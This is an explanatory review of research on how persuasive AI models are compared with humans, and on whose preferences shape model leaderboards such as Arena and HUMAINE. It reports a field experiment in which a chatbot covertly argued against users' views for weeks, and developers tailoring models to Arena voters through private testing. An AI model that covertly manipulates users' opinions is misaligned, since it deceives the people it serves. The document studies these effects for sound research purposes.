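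AI's lead over experts therefore depends partly on the medium. The paper's first version, from June 2026, was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and the current title adds "in text-based dialogue". Nobody can speak 300 words in a second. Even in text, the platform slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker texting voters could do both. The persuaders were also strangers to the recipients, whereas people often discuss politics with friends or get health advice from a doctor they know.

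The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Its human persuaders were eighteen experienced canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a control chatbot, each recipient chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

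That makes AI about three times as effective, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The confidence interval for the canvassers' effect is 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be below 2 or above 10. Recipients were giving away money they had just received from the researchers. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account is harder, and the canvassers' experience might help more there.

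### What these recipients can show

The recipients were adults from Prolific who spoke fluent English and earned about £12 an hour for taking part. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The 6,923 recipients had 18,978 conversations, an average of 2.7 each. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded those who failed an engagement check, and 3% to 5% of the rest dropped out before giving a final answer.

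Because the platform assigned persuaders at random, the comparison between AI and human persuaders is sound for these recipients. AI had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined, so a different mix of ages or political views could change the margin but would be very unlikely to put the human persuaders ahead. The choice of issues could also change the margin, since AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies.

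The sample leaves out people who would never accept an invitation to discuss politics with a stranger for money. Such people may be less interested in politics, less patient with long messages or more suspicious of the person sending them. The experiments support the claim that AI is the better persuader of people who have agreed to a conversation and are paying attention, but they do not show how many people fit that description.

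### Scoring an argument and being moved by it

Recipients report their own opinion of a policy, while raters give their opinion of the argument. An argument's ratings can therefore differ from how much it persuades. For example, an audience that already supports free school meals might give top marks to a fine speech for them without anyone changing their mind. A clumsy message might persuade several readers despite low marks because it contains one fact they didn't know.

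The raters in *This House Debates AI*, who gave Llama 3.1 its 51.2% win rate against experienced debaters, also scored each side from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The AI and the humans scored about equally on convincingness, but that score is still the rater's opinion of the argument. The raters also read both sides, which may have pulled them in opposite directions, while each of Hackenburg and colleagues' recipients heard from one persuader. The studies also used different models, so their results can't show how much of the difference between a near tie and a clear AI lead comes from the different measures.

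*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li et al., 2026) recruited 120 judges from university debate teams to compare human debates from Chinese competitions with AI debates on the same topics. The judges were not told the source of each debate. They scored several qualities from 1 to 7, including how clearly a debate expressed its values and how well it kept to a few central ones. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human debates for clarity (6.01 against 5.77), but for focus, the judges chose the human debate in 74% of direct comparisons with an AI one.

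A headline could therefore favour either side, depending on which quality it reports. The judges' training may also matter, since competitive debaters learn to build a case around a few principles and may reward this more than other readers would. The judges also rated the human debates as much more human-like (6.42, against 5.09 for the closest AI), so many of them may have recognized the source. Li and colleagues state that their results don't replace evaluations of persuasiveness.

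Some persuasion studies instead ask people how effective a message seems, which is cheaper than measuring their opinions before and after with a control group. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that these ratings may exaggerate real persuasion, partly because people give answers they consider socially acceptable.

Attitude shifts can also mislead researchers who want to know what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in a second, which compared eight persuasion strategies. The effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and recipients' sense of having learned something was associated with attitude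 change but not with action. Because the persuader who is best at changing opinions may therefore not be best at raising money, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI different instructions for the donation experiment, telling it to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

### Recipients who also argue

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited recipients and human persuaders from the same pool, 900 Prolific workers in the United States, between December 2023 and April 2024. Each worker was assigned a side at random and debated a political or social question for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another worker. Some opponents received the worker's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

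GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases in which they were equally persuasive. The figure comes from a statistical model in which personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%):

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

The 64.4% figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of the people it debated. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds advantage over human opponents was 21.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

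The article originally reported that personalized GPT-4 also did significantly better than GPT-4 without personal information. Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* of September 2026. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that personalization helped.

Every recipient in the study by Salvi and colleagues was also a debater. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, people ended up closer to the side they had been told to argue, even if they had not believed in it at first. The study therefore partly measured how well an opponent kept people from persuading themselves. Recipients who only listen and reply have less reason to harden their views.

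The human persuaders were a weak comparison group. They had no training and only a few minutes per stage, and they often had to argue for a position they didn't hold. When Salvi and colleagues kept only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, personalized GPT-4 still did better. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and it wrote less than the humans did. Its success therefore can't come from sheer volume, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider the main advantage of newer models over experts.

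### Which recipients move most

A recipient's existing opinion is the characteristic that most clearly affects the results. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones, and only two changed AI's lead over people by more than chance could explain. These were prior attitude and knowledge of the issue. AI's lead was larger among recipients who started out less favourable. It was also larger among those who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for recipients at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th.

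People with firmer opinions may also move less overall. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who began with stronger beliefs shifted less towards an AI's position. Salvi and colleagues grouped their debate topics into thirds by how strong people's opinions on them were, and the advantage of personalized GPT-4 was no longer significant in the strongest third. But the estimate for that third was still 64.2% higher odds, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%, which is too imprecise to show that strong opinions reduced the advantage.

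The direction of the argument can also matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One open conversation moved supporters of the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. When a chatbot argued covertly over several weeks, opponents moved more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022), partly because arguments for the policy were easier to work into the conversations than arguments against it. A sample of mostly supporters would therefore exaggerate the effect of the open conversation and understate the effect of covert persuasion.

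Party and country are harder to assess. Salvi and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than people on average in every demographic group, but 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions gave them little chance of detecting differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues used American topics, and Hackenburg and colleagues used British ones. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes a still uncommon kind of study, covering election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with AI changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

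Personality may matter too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the trait most clearly associated with being persuaded was a low need for cognition, meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking. People who choose to do online studies in their spare time may well differ from the public in this trait, and standard demographic weights would not correct for the difference.

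### Seven studies with an average near zero

Different studies reach different answers, as we would expect if the choice of people matters this much. Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments published up to May 2025 that compared AI and human persuasion directly. They found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 76% of the variation among the estimates came from real differences between studies, and the rest came from sampling error.

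Although AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, AI did better in some settings and worse in others. The average is out of date, since the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The variation is more useful because it shows how much a result can depend on a study's design.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic, and the format (one message or a conversation) explained the differences between studies. None of these factors was significant alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but three factors can fit 12 estimates well by chance.

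Five of the seven studies in the meta-analysis recruited participants through Prolific, one through Mechanical Turk and one through Lucid, another online source of survey participants. With so little variety, the meta-analysis can't show whether other recipients would have responded differently. One study also supplied 48% of all the participants. The seven studies did not all measure the same thing, since the one on vaccination messages asked people how effective the messages seemed.

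Hölbling and colleagues recorded ten features of each study, but not the skill of the human persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, replacing random laypeople with elite debaters cut AI's lead almost in half. Differences in skill could therefore explain some of the variation among the seven studies. A future meta-analysis could test this by recording who the persuaders were, what they earned and how long they prepared.

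### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested whether the large effects in such experiments would appear when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After participants had four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the team randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, participants in one of those two groups each had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

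| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled. The final sample was more Democratic than the three states' registered voters and more likely to have voted in 2022. Of the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, 51% were registered Democrats and 17% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters. But the sample's age distribution resembled that of voters much more closely than many online samples do. People aged 65 and over made up 22% of the final sample and 29% of registered voters, but only 5% of Salvi and colleagues' sample.

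The gap between 1 point and 21 must be due to how the groups were treated, not to an unusual sample, because both figures come from the same pool of people, assigned to their groups at random.

One possibility is that few people received the message. Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part, and that getting someone's attention is much harder. The basic calculation is:

average effect on everyone = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

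The chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with a third of users, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions to the platform to create more openings. By the end, it had still not raised the subject with 40% of users. Being in the covert group increased the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people reached.

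That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of about five. Simon's explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, because most of the gap remains even among people who heard the argument.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences about universal basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. Repetition did not seem to make up for the shorter length. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

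Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert messages could be days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening within the last 24 hours, they estimated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on those reached. This group was not chosen at random, so the estimate is only suggestive. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how much of the 21 points lasted, but the team cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

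Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again a median of 10 months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have a conversation with the AI, and the effect faded in the same way, the average voter's attitude would have moved by about 0.1 points after ten months (0.05 × 1.9).

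The field experiment does not put an upper limit on what a company could do. The team told its chatbot to raise the subject at most once per conversation, did not train the model to be more persuasive, and warned participants that they might encounter persuasive content. On the other hand, it paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views. A company that pushed harder would also be easier to catch. Even with this restraint, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

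The 1-point and 21-point results also came from different methods, one covert, brief and spread over weeks, and the other open, sustained and immediate. The experiment does not show what would happen if people chose to have long political arguments with a chatbot at home. Such arguments are rare at present. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

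A smaller experiment on the same platform falls between covert persuasion and a survey study. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a positive view to some and a balanced view to others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Assigning the topic was enough to produce a much larger effect than covert persuasion did, even though participants were using a familiar chatbot and not a survey.

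Velez and colleagues also ran a pilot with 1,000 people on Prolific, in which a single conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. Both effects are well above the 0.36 among registered voters. Prolific users may be easier to persuade, but the comparison isn't fair because the voters had already answered questions about the policy several times, which may have settled their opinions, and each study standardized its results on its own sample. Running the same conversation with both groups at once would answer the question fairly cheaply.

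### When recipients guess the purpose

Someone who rates a policy, hears an argument for it and then rates it again can easily guess what the researchers expect. Some people may report a change they haven't undergone, to be helpful or polite. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces the usual name for this problem, demand characteristics, to a 1962 paper by Orne. In a persuasion study:

measured shift = real shift + shift reported to meet expectations

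A control group doesn't necessarily remove the second part. People who have just chatted about something unrelated have no reason to think that the researchers want them to change their minds. Comparing AI with human persuaders is safer, because both groups of recipients have heard an argument and can guess that the researchers want this. AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is therefore less open to this objection than its 12.9-point effect relative to the control group. The objection would still apply if the AI's attempt to persuade were more obvious than the debaters'.

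Such guesses could also help explain the gap between 1 point and 21. Voters rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a control conversation on how much it tried to persuade them. For the covert chatbot, the difference was 0.13. If people adjust their answers to please researchers, they would have adjusted them far more after the open conversation.

Researchers can test whether participants try to help by confirming the hypothesis if they tell some of them what it is. If people do try to help, those who know the hypothesis should show larger effects. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a 2019 experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the results. That experiment did not involve persuasion by AI, and a two-way conversation may create more social pressure than a written survey. Researchers can also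 ask participants at the end what they think the study was about, though some will work it out only when they hear the question.

Warnings provide a less direct test. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some recipients a general warning before an AI tried to change their views, and this helped protect them. If recipients had been going along with any persuasion attempt they noticed, a warning should not have reduced the effect. But a warning may also suggest that the researchers want people to resist, so recipients could have shifted less to please them.

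Researchers can also make a false answer costly. Hackenburg and colleagues' recipients had to give up real money to appear persuaded, although an extra 21 pence is little enough that some might part with it just to look generous.

A long delay is probably better, because people have less reason to keep up a polite answer months later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as recipients trying to please researchers. This is good evidence that the remaining 1.9 points are real, but it can't show whether the 11 points that disappeared were real changes of opinion that faded or answers that recipients never meant.

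## Whose preferences decide comparisons between models

Most comparisons between AI models measure which of two answers people think is better, not whether an answer changed their minds. Websites and companies turn thousands of these votes into rankings, which developers quote when they release a model and customers use to choose one. Because a ranking gives each model a single score, it has to merge the preferences of everyone who voted.

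### From votes to scores

Most rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Suppose that A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.405, so the gap between A and C is 0.81. The formula then predicts that A would win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.81)), or 69%, of the votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. Real votes rarely fit exactly, so analysts choose the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible.

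The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 70-point lead means a 60% win rate. A large difference in rank can reflect a small difference in preference. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first model on the site from the fiftieth in May 2026. The paper puts the first model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53%, although the Elo formula gives 57%.

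### What a single score hides

The formula has no term for who is voting. Suppose 60% of voters belong to a group that prefers A to B 80% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that prefers B 80% of the time. A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of all votes, a lead of 42 rating points. Within each group, the favourite leads by 241 points. The ranking therefore places the two models nearly level, even though each group clearly prefers one of them.

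*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a complete set of pairwise results can hide such a split. It compares two hypothetical populations choosing among six models, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, opinions are more mixed. Every pairwise contest ends 60 to 40 in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same. In the mixed population, each person's favourite is one of the top three models, a, b and c, but in the divided one those are the three models that 40% of people like least.

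Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. For any number k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. In the divided population, 40% of people prefer f to all of the top three, more than the third the rule allows. Their alternative ranking method needs several comparisons from each user, because single votes can't show which preferences belong to the same person.

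Real votes on Arena also seem to differ between language groups. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When they ranked the models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of the five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

These movements probably overstate the real disagreement. Some of the language rankings rest on very few votes, since the team set the minimum for a group at 50. The team reports that scores within language groups were spread about a hundred times as widely as in the overall ranking. Even if the overall spread were only 50 points, the spread within a group would be 5,000 points, or odds of trillions to one. Fitted scores become this extreme when a model has won or lost all of its few contests. Votes grouped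 at random produced a much smaller spread, which suggests that language matters, but we can't tell from these data how much.

The team also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair of models. The same share would cancel if every voter had a 64% chance of preferring the better model, so this doesn't necessarily mean that groups disagree.

### Who votes and who is missing

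On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The site then reveals the names, and votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking. Nobody recruits the voters, and little is known about them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied a public log of 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address, and it contains 491,867 codes.

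Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, describes the visitors as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. The prompts support this guess. Maths and coding made up 25% of English-language contests in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2025, while the share of ChatGPT conversations on these topics fell from 12% to 5% over roughly the same period. The site mostly misses people who want an answer rather than a comparison of models. The French government runs a similar site for French speakers, and *compar:IA* (2026), the paper describing it, warns that self-selection affects its ranking too.

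Contractors who label data for AI developers are harder to study, because their work is usually private. The nearest public evidence comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies such labels. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons by Scale's contributors, who can use leading models for free. They occasionally see two answers side by side and may decline to vote. Unlike Arena, Scale knows its contributors' occupations, because it has their résumés. The pool leaves out people who don't take on this sort of work, including most senior professionals, whose time is expensive.

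*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives much more information about each judge. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who described their background and values before talking to AI models, often about contested moral or cultural questions. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying numbers, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

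PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 per country. The dataset can show that people in different places disagree, but not what Kenyans or Brazilians prefer, and it leaves out everyone who doesn't speak English.

HUMAINE is a public leaderboard from Prolific, the company that recruits participants for many of the studies described above. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner. The team weighted the results to match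 census data.

Here too, weighting can't correct for people who never join. A 70-year-old who does online studies for £9 an hour, for example, is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. The groups also aren't based on education or income. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which benefits if developers conclude that they need carefully recruited participants.

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether AI can produce professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. *GDPval* (2025) reports that, for 220 of its tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by AI models and by other professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and graders wrote detailed justifications. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. The pool did not include the clients, patients or managers who would receive the work.

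Because expert time is expensive, some evaluations have replaced expert graders with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks and checked it against two other AI models, with agreement between 72% and 77%. This suggests that the AI judges make similar judgments, but professionals might still disagree with them.

### Disagreement by age and occupation

HUMAINE found that model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Among 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and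 did best with older people.

Some movement in rank is inevitable when models are close. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and 28 models make 378 possible pairs, so a typical pair had only five to seven votes per group. To compensate, the statistical model uses data from the whole sample. The contrast between age and politics is more convincing than any single model's rank, because the same noise affects both the age and politics results.

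Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred a different model because they asked different questions, not because they would have judged the same answers differently. This distinction matters a great deal to anyone studying whether age changes judgment, but hardly at all to a developer choosing a model for older customers.

The same problem affects comparisons between experts and everyone else on voting sites. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared its general ranking with one based only on the hardest prompts from expert users:

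| | General ranking | Expert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Predicted share of votes for Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 65% |

Experts may have noticed faults that others missed, or Claude may have been better at hard questions. Separating these explanations would require ordinary voters to judge the experts' prompts.

Gu and colleagues found that occupation affected which models Scale's contributors preferred, after controlling for topic (p < 0.001). Software engineers favoured the Claude 4.5 models for coding more than other contributors did. But with more than 100,000 comparisons, even a small effect would be statistically significant. Controlling for topic also doesn't make the prompts equally difficult, because specialists ask harder questions within their own field. Gu and colleagues classed 51% of lawyers' legal questions and 61% of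 medical professionals' medical questions as highly difficult.

### The same answers before experts and laypeople

A cleaner test has both groups judge the same answers. *VisionArena* (2024) did this with Arena conversations about images. Four PhD students judged a sample of the contests again. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the site's users 72% of the time and with one another 77%. The two sets of votes produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87. This supports Arena's claim that its votes are more than noise. However, PhD students may be much like Arena's visitors, and these four were not specialists in the subject of each conversation.

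Experts and laypeople sometimes choose opposite winners, as they did in the writing contest and in some of Jha's comparisons, but in medicine they have often agreed. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare chatbot and physician replies to patients' questions on a public forum. The professionals preferred the chatbot's replies 78.6% of the time, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and laypeople also rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic.

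For questions about drug treatment, the physicians won. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports judgments of 70 pairs of replies by evaluators at three levels of experience:

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician | Found errors in the physician's reply | Found errors in the chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

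The evaluators almost always chose the same winner, but they disagreed about which replies contained errors. Their agreement was 0.94 for preference and 0.49 for errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The expert found errors in three times as many physicians' replies as the beginner did. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's replies than the beginner did, so individual thoroughness may matter as much as training. Missed errors didn't change the winner here because the chatbot was so much worse, but they could change it when two systems are closely matched.

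The winner seems to depend more on the question than on who judges. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, suggests that people often favour AI for general information and physicians for advice about a particular case. A patient panel's ratings in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* fit this pattern. The panel found chatbot and physician replies about equally complete when the message asked for general education. When the message concerned a medical decision, patients rated the physicians' replies mostly or fully complete in 45% of ratings and the chatbot's in 15%. Laypeople can therefore notice some important faults without expert help.

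Patients' backgrounds can also change their scores without changing the comparison. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated ChatGPT's explanations 0.70 points higher than those on institutions' websites, on a seven-point scale. Age and sex made no significant difference. Americans rated both sources higher than people elsewhere did. If only Americans had rated one source and only people elsewhere had rated the other, the Americans' higher ratings would have looked like a difference in quality.

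### Voters become harder to please

A pool's preferences can also change over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Part of the reason was that people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. The trend remained after Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raised people's expectations. Voters were tracked by network address, which several people can share, but sharing alone seems unlikely to produce a steady rise in harshness.

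The comparison between models was much more stable. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A ranking can therefore stay reliable through a change in standards that would distort an approval score. If customers become less satisfied with an unchanged product, the reason may be that they have used newer ones.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

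Even with a fixed pool of voters, developers can influence which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena data covering 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions under code names and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

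Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. For evenly matched opponents, the expected inflation is roughly:

inflation in Elo points = c × 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes per version and c depends on how many versions the developer tests. It is about 2.0 for 27 versions and 2.25 for 50. With 27 equal versions and 1,000 votes each, the winner's score would be about 22 points too high. That would raise its predicted win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%. But if 50 points separate the first model from the fiftieth, 22 points could be worth about twenty places.

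In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to a simulation in which private testing added more than 100 points, arguing that Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of random variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so this estimate is plausible. LMArena also pointed out that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If a model gained 9,000 fresh votes after its first 1,000, an initial inflation of 22 points would shrink to about 2.

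Collecting fresh votes corrects for luck, but not for tailoring a model to the voters. A developer that tests 27 versions can learn which tone, length and layout Arena's visitors like. Before Llama 4's release, Meta entered a version that Arena's operators later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena argues in its defence that a model that pleases more people has improved. This is true for the people who vote but much less certain for everyone else, and more votes from the same pool wouldn't settle it.

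The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the data would win over human voters. The objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but examples of what voters ask and prefer would probably help a developer please them.

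One dispute, over open models' share of activity, was mostly about definitions. LMArena rejected the claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues had separately counted models whose developers release everything (8.9%) and models whose developers release only the trained weights (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

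LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. As evidence, it said that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the critics worked. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had done no private testing until they began it for their study. Some developers evidently knew how to use the policy better than others, even though it may have been open to everyone.

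Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's rules as of April 2026, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), do neither. Developers may still test multiple versions in private, as capacity allows, and Arena still shares conversations from these tests with them. If a developer releases a model after private testing, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't stop developers from tailoring models to the site.

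### Experts or ordinary users

LMArena's *FAQ* argues that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". The argument is strong where users can judge the relevant qualities themselves. A patient knows whether an explanation made sense, and a programmer's manager knows whether a report answered the question, while an expert judging for them has to guess. Experts also share professional tastes that their clients may not care about, as the preferences of trained writers suggest.

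But people can't penalise an error they don't notice, and a confident wrong answer may please them more than a cautious right one. Users know what they like, but as with the medical chatbots in India, their preferences don't establish which advice is better. People may also prefer an answer without preferring its source. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists rated AI answers highly compared with therapists' answers, yet 76% of participants would rather ask a human therapist such questions.

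Some qualities are hard for any group of raters to judge from a short conversation. HUMAINE's participants called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Most people had asked for everyday information, so the models had few opportunities to behave badly. A more representative sample would have had the same difficulty, since testing safety requires prompts that could elicit unsafe answers.

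The choice of pool therefore depends on the claim:

| Pool | What its votes can support | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | Which model these visitors prefer on their own prompts | What the general public prefers, or which model is more accurate |
| Scale's contributors | Whether preferences vary by occupation within this workforce | What lawyers or doctors in general prefer |
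| PRISM participants | How people with different values rate answers to contested questions | Reliable rankings for most individual countries |
| HUMAINE participants | Which model UK and US online participants prefer, by age or politics | Preferences elsewhere, or which model is safer |
| GDPval graders | Whether AI work meets a profession's standards | Whether clients would be better served |

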